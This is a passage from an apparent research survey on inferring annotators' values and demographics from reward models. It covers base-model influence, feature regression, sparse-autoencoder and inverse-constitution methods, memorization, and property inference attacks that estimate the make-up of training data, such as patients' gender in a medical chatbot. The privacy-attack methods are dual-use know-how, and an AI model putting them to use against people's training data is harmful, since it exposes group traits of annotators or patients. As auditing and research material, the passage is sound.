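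$$\log \frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)}$$

ranks replies exactly as the reward that would turn the first model into the second. One can therefore ask what reward would turn Gemma into Llama, even though nobody made Llama that way.

The raw log-ratio exaggerates differences between replies that neither model would ever give. Suppose that the probability of "Freedom" is 0.1 in the first model and 0.5 in the second. Its log-ratio is $\ln 5 \approx 1.6$. A meaningless fragment whose probability rises from $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-8}$ has a log-ratio of 9.2, so it would rank far above "Freedom". Christian and colleagues fixed this by multiplying the log-ratio by the token's average probability in the two models. With $p$ for the first model's probability and $q$ for the second's, the mixture-weighted log-ratio is

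$$\text{MWLR} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)(\log q - \log p).$$

"Freedom" now scores 0.48, and the fragment scores less than a ten-millionth. The weighted score shows where the two models' likely answers differ most, but it is no longer the reward that would turn one model into the other.

To test the measure, the researchers planted values in a copy of Gemma by training it on 360 examples to answer positive prompts with ten words from the authority list, including "obedience", "hierarchy" and "duty". They then compared the copy with the original on nine prompts not used in training. The weighted score ranked all ten planted words highest when the prompt's formatting matched the training examples. When it didn't match, the score still tied for best among the eight measures they tried. The score was also close to zero for every other category in the moral dictionary.

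This was an easy test, because the copy had been trained on the examples 50 times and answered every test prompt with one of the ten words. The influence of one group of annotators is probably far weaker and spread over many more words. The test shows that the measure can detect a large planted change, but not whether it can detect a change in who labelled the data.

By this measure, "Freedom" was the answer that most distinguished Llama from Gemma. "Love" ranked second among the answers that distinguished Gemma, behind a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of three Gemma 2 models with seven Llama 3 models, and the gap generally grew with model size. Differences in size therefore can't explain why the two families diverge.

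However, *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* reports that rewards calculated from log-ratios generalize worse than those of an ordinary reward model, especially to unfamiliar text, even when both kinds of model learn from the same data and start from the same language model.

### How far labels move a model

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from the two small instruction-tuned models, using the same data and settings for both. One dataset, Skywork, had about 77,000 preference pairs. They also drew samples of about 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a second dataset, Unified Feedback. They saved each model every 1,000 training steps and ran the token search on the saved versions.

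With the Skywork data, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four saved versions, and then leveled off without closing. The same labels pushed the two models in opposite directions. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for communion words such as "neighbors", while the Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered them for "accuracy" and "decision".

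The choice of dataset made little difference, but the amount of data mattered. Mitigating the gap between Gemma and Llama took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Verhoeven and colleagues trained their models on far fewer, 58,000 or so PRISM pairs, so an investigator can't assume that a reward model trained on a dataset of that size no longer reflects its base model's values.

Even 100,000 pairs may not be enough for other base models. A reward model built on Qwen2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, favored communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. Its gap with the Llama-based model did not narrow with the Skywork data, and the two still differed clearly after about 106,000 pairs of Unified Feedback.

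The developer of the "love" and "freedom" models used more than 630,000 pairs, and a large gap remained. But the developer also used a different training method, which keeps the part of the base model that generates text and penalizes the loss of its writing ability. This may have preserved more of the base model's values, so the effects of the method and the amount of data need to be tested separately. In their own runs, Christian and colleagues adjusted the models through a small set of added parameters, which may also have limited how far the labels could move the models.

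The effect of a set of opinions on a chatbot shows a similar dependence on where training starts, and it also depends on the training method. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a Llama model to give different mixtures of Democrats' and Republicans' answers to poll questions, then trained each copy again on a new mixture. When they used DPO, an evenly balanced mixture left the copies close to where they had started, and shifting a strongly partisan copy back to neutral took a clear majority of answers from the other party. When they trained the copies directly on example answers, a roughly balanced mixture was enough to remove the leaning.

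Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, examined a different conflict of values. In each scenario, someone asks a speaker for an opinion on a cake, a poem or a presentation. The chatbot is told how many stars the speaker would really give it and picks one of eight remarks, such as "not amazing". The researchers used psychologists' model of polite speech to estimate, from these choices, how much weight the chatbot gave to being accurate, making the listener feel good, and appearing honest or kind.

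Chatbots trained from Qwen2.5 put more weight on accuracy than chatbots trained from Llama 3.1, with either of two preference datasets and either of two algorithms. Both models put more weight on accuracy when trained on UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled, than when trained on Anthropic's human comparisons. The largest shifts came in the first quarter of training, and the difference between the two models never disappeared.

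The DPO runs give better evidence about labels, because the other runs, which used proximal policy optimization, took their scores from the same ready-made reward model whichever dataset the researchers were studying. Each run made only one pass through the data, so longer training might have weakened the influence of the starting model.

### A political leaning without political labels

In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models favor one side of politics. They had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, on the same topic and in a similar style. They scored both statements in each pair with three open reward models, including UltraRM, one of the seven that Elle compared with opinion polls.

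All three gave left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The larger models leaned further left, but they were trained on different data, so size may not be the reason. The leaning was especially strong on climate change, but right-leaning statements scored higher on taxation.

The left lean could have come from left-leaning annotators. To test whether it could arise without political opinions in the labels, Fulay and colleagues trained reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. They used four datasets covering science questions, facts from Wikipedia, common misconceptions and simple facts about the world. At most about 2% of any dataset concerned politics, and they removed the political examples they found. They built 12 kinds of reward model from these datasets and three sizes of Pythia, an open language model, and 11 of them still scored left-leaning statements higher.

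They also checked whether the models had picked up on style, which could happen if words like "not" were more common in both false and right-leaning statements. A simple model that could use only short sequences of words reproduced the leaning on only one of the four datasets, the one written by AI systems, so style doesn't explain most of the result. Left-leaning statements also probably didn't score higher just because they were more accurate, since the leaning was strongest on labor unions, where disputes are mostly about values, rather than on climate change.

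Fulay and colleagues left the source of the leaning open. The base model is a plausible candidate. A new reward model's output layer usually starts with random numbers, so its scores are meaningless until training begins, but the model inherits the base model's way of representing text. That representation affects how training on some replies changes the scores of others. If Pythia represents left-leaning statements as more similar to true ones, labels that reward truth will also raise the scores of left-leaning statements, even if nobody expressed a political preference.

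The test itself could also favor one side. For instance, GPT-3.5 may write more convincing left-leaning statements. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) shows how a measuring tool can create an apparent leaning. A chatbot's internal activity had an average partisan score of 0.169, but about two-thirds of that score was a constant from the measuring tool, which was trained on tweets by members of Congress. Comparing two reward models on the same statements avoids much of this problem, because a flaw in the statements should affect both.

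### Comparing models that share a base

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes any systematic tilt in a learned reward as "a statistical footprint of the feedback distribution". This holds under the paper's assumptions, which ignore limits on data and model capacity. In practice, an investigator has to separate the effects of the feedback from the values the reward model inherited from its base model.

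One way to separate out the base model's values is to compare a reward model with its starting point. For a chatbot trained with DPO, the log-ratio between the finished and starting models' probabilities gives this comparison directly. The comparison is harder for an ordinary reward model because its starting model doesn't produce reward scores. Researchers can instead rank words by their probability in the base model, but probability is a poor measure of value. In 2025, Christian and colleagues listed the most likely answers to the "greatest thing" question, and the untuned Gemma models' lists included "The", "Pizza" and "Chocolate".

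Even an exact record of how the scores changed would not show what the annotators wanted. Suppose that $B$ is the lead of communion words over agency words at the start of training, measured in percentile ranks, and that the labels pull this lead towards a value $T$. If training covers a fraction $\lambda$ of the distance, the final lead is

$$F = (1 - \lambda)B + \lambda T.$$

Suppose communion's lead over agency starts at 20 for Gemma and −10 for Llama, with $T = 8$ and $\lambda = 0.6$. The Gemma-based model then ends at 12.8 and the Llama-based one at 0.8. Someone who saw only the Gemma-based model might infer from communion's shrinking lead that the annotators cared about agency, while someone who saw only the Llama-based one would infer the reverse. With both runs, we can calculate that the gap between the models shrank from 30 to 12, so $\lambda = 1 - 12/30 = 0.6$, and solving for $T$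 gives 8.

This calculation requires a developer to have trained two base models on the same labels, as some have. It also assumes that $\lambda$ and $T$ are the same for both models, and the Qwen result shows that this assumption can be false. If the gap between the two models doesn't narrow, the formula gives $\lambda = 0$ and no estimate of $T$.

A better comparison for learning about annotators uses one base model and two sets of labels. The starting lead then cancels:

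$$F_1 - F_2 = \lambda(T_1 - T_2).$$

If one pool's labels pull towards 8 and another's towards 3, the finished models differ by 3 points. The comparison correctly shows which set of labels favored communion more, but it understates the difference, and the investigator needs to know $\lambda$ to correct for this. An outsider who has a single reward model and knows its base can train a second model from that base on a public dataset, then compare the two to see how the unknown labels differ from the public ones.

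Researchers can combine both kinds of comparison by training each of two base models on each of two datasets. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) uses this kind of design to trace reasoning errors in chatbots. A tendency that changes with the dataset likely comes from the tuning data, while one that changes only with the base model likely comes from pretraining.

Two reward models trained from the same base can differ for reasons other than their labels. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes several reward models that shared a frozen Gemma model and the same training data, and differed only in their final scoring layers. They disagreed about the same replies because of limited data and randomness in training. An investigator should therefore train several models on each set of labels and check that models trained on different sets differ more than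 models trained on the same set. The training method and the number of pairs should also be the same for each set, since both affect how much of the base model's influence remains.

The effect that remains after these precautions comes from the whole dataset, not from the annotators alone. Two datasets may differ in their prompts, the chatbots that wrote the replies and the instructions to annotators. Reward models can also magnify quirks in how preferred replies are written, as *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found in models trained on the Skywork data. To isolate the annotators, researchers would have to give the same pairs of replies and the same instructions to two different groups of people. Even then, a difference between the models would show that the groups chose differently, but not whether age, religion or something else about them was responsible.

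The starting point may also reflect the preferences of earlier annotators. Most of these reward models began as instruction-tuned models, which companies often train with human feedback. The blog post *where do llm values come from* tracks 265 values through the training of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released every stage. The largest changes came from training on example replies, which made the model more cautious about unsafe requests, and then on preference pairs, which reversed much of that change. A reward model built on the finished Olmo would inherit the effects of both steps, and comparing it with the finished Olmo would attribute those effects to the base model.

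## Describing a reward model's preferences in plain language

Probing a reward model produces scores, but someone still has to work out what the high-scoring replies have in common. Researchers have developed systematic methods for describing this in statements such as "prefers replies that refuse violent requests". Some methods examine only the preference dataset, so they describe what the annotators chose. Others examine the trained reward model, so their descriptions also reflect what was lost in training and what came from the base model.

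### Regressing scores on named features

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) examines two reward models that OpenAssistant built from the same small language model. One learned from three datasets of summaries, answers and synthetic comparisons, and the other from those three plus Anthropic's comparisons. Differences between the two should therefore come mostly from Anthropic's dataset.

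The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo read both texts in each of Anthropic's 160,800 pairs and mark which of 19 features each text had. The dataset was meant to teach two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness. The other 17 were features a model might learn to reward by accident, such as eloquence. For each reward model, the researchers then fitted the regression

$$r(t) = \alpha_i + \sum_k \beta_k x_k(t) + \varepsilon,$$

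where $t$ is one of the two texts in pair $i$, and $x_k(t)$ is 1 if the text has feature $k$ and 0 if it doesn't. The constant $\alpha_i$ absorbs whatever the two texts share, including the prompt, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining error. The coefficient $\beta_k$ is the number of points that feature $k$ adds to the score when the other features stay the same.

For harmlessness, the coefficient was −0.85 in the model without Anthropic's data and 2.09 in the model with it. If two replies differ only in that one is harmless, the first model predicts a 30% chance that people prefer the harmless one, and the second predicts 89%, by the Bradley–Terry formula. The coefficient for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81.

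The labels clearly affected the model, but this effect is weak evidence of the annotators' own values. Some of Anthropic's annotators were following instructions to judge harmlessness, so the coefficient may reflect the company's priorities more than theirs.

The model also failed to reproduce many of the labels. It gave the human-preferred reply the higher score in 74% of pairs, up from 57% without Anthropic's data. The 26% it got wrong included 8% that the earlier model had ranked correctly. GPT-4 Turbo also tended to disagree with the human labels on the pairs the model got wrong. Where it favored one reply, it agreed with the annotators on 86% of the pairs that both reward models ranked correctly, but on only 34% of those that both got wrong.

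Revel and colleagues suggest that the language models share an interpretation of "helpful" and "harmless" that sometimes differs from the annotators'. Values inherited from the base model, like those Christian and colleagues found, could contribute to this. But GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of the pairs, so some of the failures probably come from noise in the labels.

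Small changes in tone also affected the results. After another language model reworded 1% of the pairs without changing their meaning, the share ranked correctly fell from 74% to 71%. If the rewording made the preferred reply less positive, the odds of a new error rose by 13%.

The main weakness of this approach is that someone has to write the list of features. If religiosity isn't on it, the regression can't find a preference for religious replies, and may attribute the effect to a related feature such as warmth. The marks also depend on the language model that assigns them, and Revel and colleagues found that some marks changed when they used a different model.

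A fixed list of criteria can even hide a preference by design. Gaebler and colleagues built a reward model from 89 written criteria and restricted the signs of its coefficients so that undesirable behavior cannot raise the reward. If the annotators had liked such behavior, the coefficients would not show it.

### Finding the features in the data

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli et al., 2025) introduces a method that needs no predefined list of features. It analyzes the dataset rather than a trained reward model, and distinguishes measurable preferences from expressed ones. A measurable preference is a feature on which the paired replies differ, so annotators could favor or disfavor it when choosing between them. An expressed preference is a measurable preference that predicts the labels.

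The method converts each reply in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one embedding from the other. The researchers then train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This is a small network that has to reconstruct its input from only a few active features. They allow 32 features per dataset, with about four active for any pair. A positive value means that reply A has more of the feature, and a negative value that reply B does.

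Next, GPT-5 reads five pairs with high values for a feature and describes what distinguishes the replies, for example "uses emojis". A smaller model applies that description to 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the description only if the results correlate significantly with the feature's values. Up to this point, the method has not used the labels.

Finally, a logistic regression tests whether each feature predicts the annotators' choices:

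$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell).$$

Here $z_j$ is the value of feature $j$ and $\ell$ is the difference in word count, which the researchers include because annotators often prefer longer replies. They convert $\beta_j$ into a change in win rate, meaning how much more often a reply wins when it has the feature.

To see how much the features miss, Movva and colleagues compared them with an ordinary reward model trained on the same data. They scored both by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. Across five datasets, the features averaged 0.672 and the reward model 0.766. The features achieved 93% of the reward model's improvement over guessing on LMArena, a website where visitors vote between anonymous chatbots, but only 30% on Anthropic's dataset. A short list of statements can therefore summarize some datasets well but miss most of what a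 reward model learns from other datasets.

The features seem to correspond to annotators' reasons. Some annotators in Community Alignment explained their choices in their own words. A language model judged that 60% of these explanations matched at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33% for four inactive features chosen at random.

### Contrasts between datasets

Different datasets expressed very different preferences.

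| Dataset | Feature of the reply | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Anthropic | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Has a neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |

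Flippant jokes helped a reply on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in Anthropic's dataset. This difference could come from the setting rather than the kind of people choosing, since the same person might enjoy a joke in a Reddit thread and mark it down when a company is paying her to evaluate a chatbot.

Community Alignment's annotators probably rejected replies that mentioned sustainability because those replies missed the point of the request. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability had little to do with what people had asked. One person who wanted ideas for a formal outfit was advised to rent or buy second-hand, and a beginner who wanted help building a website was told to find a host that used renewable energy. A reward model could still learn from these choices to penalize any mention of sustainability, and a probe would then find what looked like an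 anti-environmental value. An investigator might easily misread that result as a sign that the annotators cared little about the environment, and perhaps that they leaned right, although 75% of them described themselves as centrist or left-leaning.

Preferences found in a dataset can strongly affect a model trained on it. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on LMArena's votes and tested it on the safety questions in the public benchmark RewardBench 2. It chose correctly 8.9% of the time, far below the 25% expected from guessing. They then reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and retrained the model. Its accuracy on the safety questions rose to 46.2%, with no significant loss on other kinds of questions.

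### What the labels cannot express

If no pair in the dataset differs on a feature, the labels contain no information about it. Suppose a reward model includes a term $\beta x$, where $x$ measures how traditional a reply's values are, as opposed to secular. In the Bradley–Terry formula, this term contributes

$$\beta (x_A - x_B).$$

If both replies in every pair are equally traditional, the difference in traditionalism is always zero and $\beta$ disappears from the loss. Every value of $\beta$ then fits the labels equally well, whether the annotators were devout or atheist, and hiring more annotators would not help.

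If the annotators' labels never addressed secular and traditional values, the reward model will still score a prayer above or below a piece of secular advice. That score comes from the base model, or from features the annotators did compare, such as warmth. A probe will therefore produce a result about these values, but refining the probe cannot recover the annotators' view of them.

A dataset with only a few relevant pairs is not much better. If 1% of PRISM's roughly 58,000 pairs differed on this feature, about 580 choices would be informative. That might be enough to estimate the pool's overall leaning, but it is less than one choice for every two annotators.

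Zhang and colleagues showed that this is a practical problem. They asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose between replies written to represent different values. In every country, many people preferred traditional replies and many preferred secular ones. People were similarly divided between replies that stressed economic and physical security and replies that stressed personal autonomy. But when answering in English, the 21 chatbots the researchers tested almost always gave secular replies that stressed autonomy, which matched only 41% of people's preferences.

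The researchers then tried to teach language models each of these values using four methods, including DPO. All four worked poorly with PRISM's original replies, although 21 chatbots had written them. They worked much better with replies from a single chatbot that the researchers had told to represent diverse values. Finding no sign of traditional values in a reward model is therefore weak evidence that its annotators were secular.

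An investigator with access to the dataset can check for this problem before looking for values, because finding measurable preferences doesn't require labels. In PRISM, Movva and colleagues found that replies differed mainly in tone and in whether they engaged with the question. In Community Alignment, replies differed more in content, such as whether they discussed social justice or offered practical steps instead of advice about mindset.

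### A separate weight for each annotator

Community Alignment records which annotator made each choice, so Movva and colleagues could also measure how much people disagreed about a feature. They gave each annotator $a$ her own weight:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_{j,a} z_j + \gamma \ell), \qquad \beta_{j,a} \sim \mathcal{N}(\beta_j, \tau_j^2).$$

$\beta_j$ is the pool's average weight on a feature, and $\tau_j$ is how far individual annotators' weights spread around that average. The most divisive feature was whether a reply used paragraphs instead of a list. Its average weight was −0.37, so most annotators preferred lists, but the spread was 0.42, and an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs.

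Replies that offered cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details had an average weight of −0.26 and a spread of 0.21. If the weights follow a bell curve, as the model assumes, about 11% of annotators favored such replies. An ordinary reward model would learn only that these replies tend to lose, so its scores would not reveal that minority.

Estimating the weight one person gives a feature takes little data. The researchers first fitted average weights using people who had made fewer than 100 choices. They then adjusted the weight on paragraphs for each of the more active annotators, using up to 16 of that person's conversations. Each person's weight started at the pool's average and moved further from it as evidence accumulated. With 16 conversations, the adjustment improved AUC on the person's other choices by about 1.1 percentage points, which is a small gain but came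 from personalizing only one feature.

Some weights also varied with demographics. Political groups differed in how they judged cultural or spiritual reflections ($p = 1.4 \times 10^{-13}$) and sustainability ($p = 3.3 \times 10^{-7}$). Annotators from different countries differed in how they judged replies that promoted traditional, cautious choices that respect authority. Age, gender and education were associated with whether annotators preferred paragraphs or lists.

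Someone trying to infer an annotator pool's make-up would need differences like these. However, in a large dataset even a tiny difference can have a tiny $p$-value, and Movva and colleagues do not report how large the differences were or which group preferred what. The group regression also treats every choice as independent, although each annotator made many, which can make a difference look more certain than it is.

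### Principles written by a language model

Constitutional AI is a training method in which a language model judges replies according to a written list of principles. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reversed this process. They start with a preference dataset and look for the list of at most $n$ principles that best allows a language model to reproduce its labels:

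$$\arg\max_{c}\ \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\, p_M(c)\big) \quad \text{such that } |c| \le n.$$

Here $p_o$ stands for the original labels and $p_M(c)$ for the choices language model $M$ makes when following the principles $c$. Like the autoencoder method, this one describes the dataset.

A language model first reads individual pairs and proposes principles that could explain each choice, such as "select the more polite output". The algorithm groups similar principles into clusters and keeps one at random from each. A language model then applies each remaining principle to the dataset, noting which reply the principle favors or that the principle isn't relevant. The algorithm discards principles that don't help reproduce the labels or that apply to less than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the rest by the number of labels they predict correctly minus the number they predict incorrectly, and keeps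 the top $n$.

The best evidence that the principles carry information about the labels comes from a test with reversed labels. Findeis and colleagues used AlpacaEval's 648 comparisons, each judged by four people. GPT-4o already agreed with most of the majority labels without any principles, so the original data could not show whether the principles helped. They therefore reversed every label and extracted principles from half of the pairs. On the other half, GPT-4o matched 34% of the reversed labels without the principles and 61% with them.

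They also used the method to explain differences between groups in PRISM. People born in one region had ranked the chatbot Mistral-7b unusually high, and people born in another had ranked Llama-2-7b unusually low. The extracted principles suggested that the first group liked concise replies, while many of the second group's principles were preferences for more detail.

This explanation is weaker than it sounds. For the first group, the researchers used only 30 pairs, and Mistral-7b had won all of them. Any principle that fits those pairs has to describe how Mistral-7b's replies differ from those of other chatbots, so people from anywhere who chose Mistral-7b might have produced the same list. The researchers also tested the principles on the same pairs they had extracted them from, because there were too few pairs to set some aside.

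Findeis and colleagues caution that different lists of principles can explain the same labels equally well, and that the annotators may not have used any of those principles. They warn especially about demographic explanations, since someone could pick whichever list supports a prejudice.

The two dataset methods sometimes agree, as when both found that PRISM's annotators tended to favor neutral replies. But when Movva and colleagues compared the top ten statements from each method on five datasets, 43 of the 50 from their own method significantly predicted the labels, compared with 28 of the 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI. The Inverse Constitutional AI lists for LMArena did not include the preference for unsafe replies.

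An investigator who has only a trained reward model could still use either method by scoring many pairs of replies and treating the model's choices as labels. The resulting statements would describe the model. *RewardExplainer* (2026) more directly trains a language model to explain a reward model's preferences, using counterfactual changes in the reward as feedback. This feedback shows whether an explanation is true of the model, but not whether the preference came from the annotators.

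### Different verdicts from the same principles

Even an accurate list of principles doesn't determine which reply to choose when the principles conflict. Suppose two principles favor reply A and a third, the most accurate of the three, favors reply B. A majority vote would choose A, but following the most accurate principle would mean choosing B. A language model given the list might choose either, depending on how it weighs the principles.

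In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) measured how much the final choice depends on the executor, their term for whatever turns a list of principles into a choice. They used six language models to extract principles from PRISM, AlpacaEval and LMArena, then compared several executors on each list. A language model and a majority vote chose the same reply only 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if both chose at random.

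The language model matched 64.5% of the human labels, compared with 60.7% for the majority vote. Clifford and colleagues argue that some of this accuracy comes from the language model rather than the principles, because the model can fill gaps and settle conflicts using its own preferences. When they rewrote vague principles and removed weak ones, agreement between the two methods rose to 78% and their accuracy became nearly equal.

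Language models also interpreted the same principle differently. When two models both classed a principle as relevant to a pair, their results for which reply it favored matched about 73% of the time. Results from repeated runs of the same model matched about 81% of the time, so only part of the difference between models was random. Different models also extracted different lists of principles from the same dataset, although the lists reproduced the labels about equally well.

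The features from sparse autoencoders also depend on the researcher's tools. Verhoeven and colleagues tried to reproduce Movva and colleagues' features for PRISM and Community Alignment, using embeddings from a small Llama model instead of OpenAI's. They struggled to find the same features, and many of the features they did find were nearly identical to each other.

A statement such as "these annotators valued neutrality" therefore partly reflects the interpreter. An auditor can test it by repeating the analysis with a different language model and executor, and by reading the pairs it is based on.

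### What reward models memorize

The methods described so far look for preferences that hold across a dataset. Verhoeven and colleagues looked instead for choices that a reward model has to memorize. They defined a pair's counterfactual memorization as

$$\text{CM} = \mathbb{E}\big[p \mid \text{pair in training data}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[p \mid \text{pair not in training data}\big],$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the annotator's actual choice. If the models give a choice 95% when they have trained on it and 40% when they haven't, its memorization is 0.55. A gap like this is also what membership inference exploits.

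Each annotator's choices appeared in 20 of the dataset's 25 training subsets. The researchers left all of an annotator's choices out of the other five, rather than single pairs, so that a model trained on those subsets couldn't learn that person's taste from the remaining choices.

They then fitted a small network that predicted memorization from facts about each pair. The facts included 84 automatically measured features, such as length, emotion and sycophancy, along with what the datasets recorded about the annotators and chatbots. For each group of facts, they calculated the average size of its effect on the prediction.

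| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Which chatbot wrote the reply | 0.45 | Not applicable |
| How strongly people preferred one reply | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Length and complexity | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Facts about the annotator | 0.06 | 0.19 |

In PRISM, the identity of the chatbot mattered more than seven times as much as everything recorded about the annotator. The reward models were not given the name of the chatbot that wrote each reply, so they must have recognized its style. They learned that some chatbots usually win, and had to memorize the cases where those chatbots lost. The effect of a chatbot's style is easily mistaken for a group's taste, so the explanation of regional preferences for Mistral-7b seems even less secure.

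The reward models relied more on simple cues, such as length and compliance with the request, when scoring pairs they had not trained on. Probes normally use new text, so they may overstate how much a model relies on these cues and understate preferences it learned only for particular examples.

The models were small, with 1 billion parameters, but a less extensive run with 3 billion parameters led to the same conclusions. The researchers trained for three passes through the data to make memorization easier to study, although accuracy on new pairs was best after one. A developer who stopped earlier would probably see less memorization. The estimates for individual pairs are noisy because the researchers trained only five models without each annotator.

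### Education or recruitment wave

Most of the annotator effect in Community Alignment came from people with at most a secondary education. A breakdown by Verhoeven and colleagues shows how closely this group overlaps with the second recruitment wave.

| | First recruitment wave | Second recruitment wave |
|---|---|---|
| At most secondary education | 2% | 13% |
| More than secondary education | 85% | 1% |

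(The percentages are shares of all annotators and add up to 101 because of rounding.)

Almost everyone in the second wave had at most a secondary education, so the two groups nearly coincide. Suppose the models predict these people's choices 10 percentage points less accurately than everyone else's. Education could account for all 10 points, the wave could, or each could account for five. Only data from people who belong to one group but not the other can distinguish these explanations. The subset of about 770 annotators that the researchers used would include roughly 15 people from one of these mismatched groups and 8 from the other.

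The waves were several months apart, and recruiters may have found people or explained the task differently in each. In their discussion, Verhoeven and colleagues list the recruitment wave among the artifacts of how the datasets were built. The same overlap could explain some of the differences by education that Movva and colleagues found in the same dataset.

High memorization also does not show that a group has distinct values. The less educated annotators might share a taste that the majority outvoted, so that models trained without their choices predicted them badly. Or they might have chosen less consistently, which would also raise memorization because a model has to memorize random labels. Asking some of them to judge the same pairs twice would help distinguish these explanations.

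An outsider with only the finished reward model could not detect the recruitment wave. If the model behaved like those trained on less educated annotators from this dataset, that might mean only that its unknown annotators resembled the second wave in some way other than education. Developers could prevent this problem by recruiting the same mix of people in every wave. For an existing dataset, they can at least publish each annotator's wave alongside their demographics, so that researchers can compare people who joined at the same time.

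## Estimating the make-up of the training pool by property inference

Property inference is a way of estimating the make-up of a reward model's annotator pool, such as the share who were women, which an investigator can't tell just from knowing that the model prefers warm replies. She trains her own models on data whose make-up she knows, learns how their behavior changes with that make-up, and then examines the reward model in question. Researchers developed the method as a privacy attack, but an auditor could use it in the same way.

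### A game with two candidate pools

Suri and Evans (2021), in *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks*, define property inference as a game between a trainer and an adversary. In a version for annotators, the trainer flips a coin to choose between a pool with 30% women and a pool with 70% women. The trainer recruits that pool, trains a reward model on its labels and hands over the model. The investigator, who plays the adversary, guesses which pool it was. Her advantage is

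$$\text{Adv} = \big|\Pr[\text{guess } 70\% \mid \text{pool was } 70\%] - \Pr[\text{guess } 70\% \mid \text{pool was } 30\%]\big|.$$

Random guessing gives an advantage of 0 and perfect guessing gives 1. If she is right 70% of the time whichever pool the trainer used, her advantage is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

The investigator needs two proportions worth comparing, and a real pool may match neither. If she were comparing 30% women with 70% and the true figure was 55%, she would still have to choose one of the two. Suri and Evans acknowledge that their definition does not directly cover estimating a proportion, although some of their attacks do estimate one. They also point out that most earlier attacks compared very different datasets, and often worked only when one of the proportions was 0 or 100%.

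Suri and Evans make a model's leakage easier to interpret by comparing it with what the adversary would learn from seeing some of the training records. For the two pools here, someone who saw the gender of nine randomly chosen annotators and guessed from the majority would identify the pool 90% of the time. A reward model that let an adversary identify the pool with 90% accuracy would therefore reveal about as much as nine annotators' profiles. In some of Suri and Evans's experiments, which did not involve reward models, the attacks revealed as much as dozens of records would.

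Developers of reward models normally leave the sensitive trait out of the training data, but this does not prevent these attacks, because other features are correlated with the trait. Differential privacy also does little to prevent them, since it limits the influence of single records rather than that of a whole group.

### Learning from models of known composition

Ateniese and colleagues described the first property inference attack in 2013. They inferred, for example, the accents of the people whose speech had trained a voice-recognition system. Ganju and colleagues extended the attack to neural networks in 2018.

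*Lessons Learned* (Stock, Wettlaufer and colleagues, 2022) explains the usual procedure using the example of a network that detects smiles in photographs. The investigator wants to know whether men appeared in 70% of the training photographs or in half of them. She collects her own photographs, called auxiliary data, and assembles one set with each proportion. She trains many shadow models on each set, copying the design of the target model. She then trains a classifier to identify which set a shadow model was trained on, and applies that classifier to the target.

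The classifier can work from the shadow models' internal weights or from their outputs. Weights are hard to compare because two networks can perform the same calculation with their neurons in a different order. Ganju and colleagues solved this by treating each layer's neurons as an unordered set. Working from outputs is simpler, and Suri and Evans found that output-based attacks needing little compute often did as well as compute-heavy attacks based on weights. *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an output-based attack on an image classifier that was right 89% of the time. Slightly altering the test images to bring out differences between the models raised that to 96%.

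For a reward model, the outputs would be its scores on a probe. If the investigator can closely reproduce the target's training, the classifier also learns to account for distortions, such as those from early stopping, that would mislead her if she solved the mixture equation instead.

The outputs of models that generate text or images can also reveal the make-up of their training data. For example, *Property Inference Attacks Against GANs* (2021) estimates the proportion of white people among the faces used to train an image generator, and suggests using such attacks to check whether a generator learned from biased data.

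### Patients' gender in a medical chatbot

In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) extended property inference to large language models with a benchmark called PropInfer. It uses ChatDoctor, a collection of patients' questions and doctors' answers. GPT-4o labelled the patient's gender wherever the text made it clear, directly or through clues such as a mention of pregnancy. The researchers reserved about half of the 29,791 labelled conversations as auxiliary data.

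They drew training sets of 6,500 conversations from the other half, with three sets for each proportion of female patients (30%, 50% and 70%). They fine-tuned three base models on these sets in two ways, training them to predict either the whole conversation, including the patient's question, or only the doctor's answer.

The first attack uses only the target model's outputs. The investigator sends an opening such as "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question." and lets the model continue. GPT-4o labels the patient's gender in thousands of these continuations, and the share of women is the estimate. About 500 continuations were enough to bring the error below 2 percentage points for one of the models.

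The second attack used at least 35 shadow models, trained on datasets in which the share of women ranged from 20% to 80%. The researchers measured how often words such as "her", "himself" and "ovaries" appeared in each shadow model's output. They trained a program to predict the share of women from these frequencies, then applied it to the target model.

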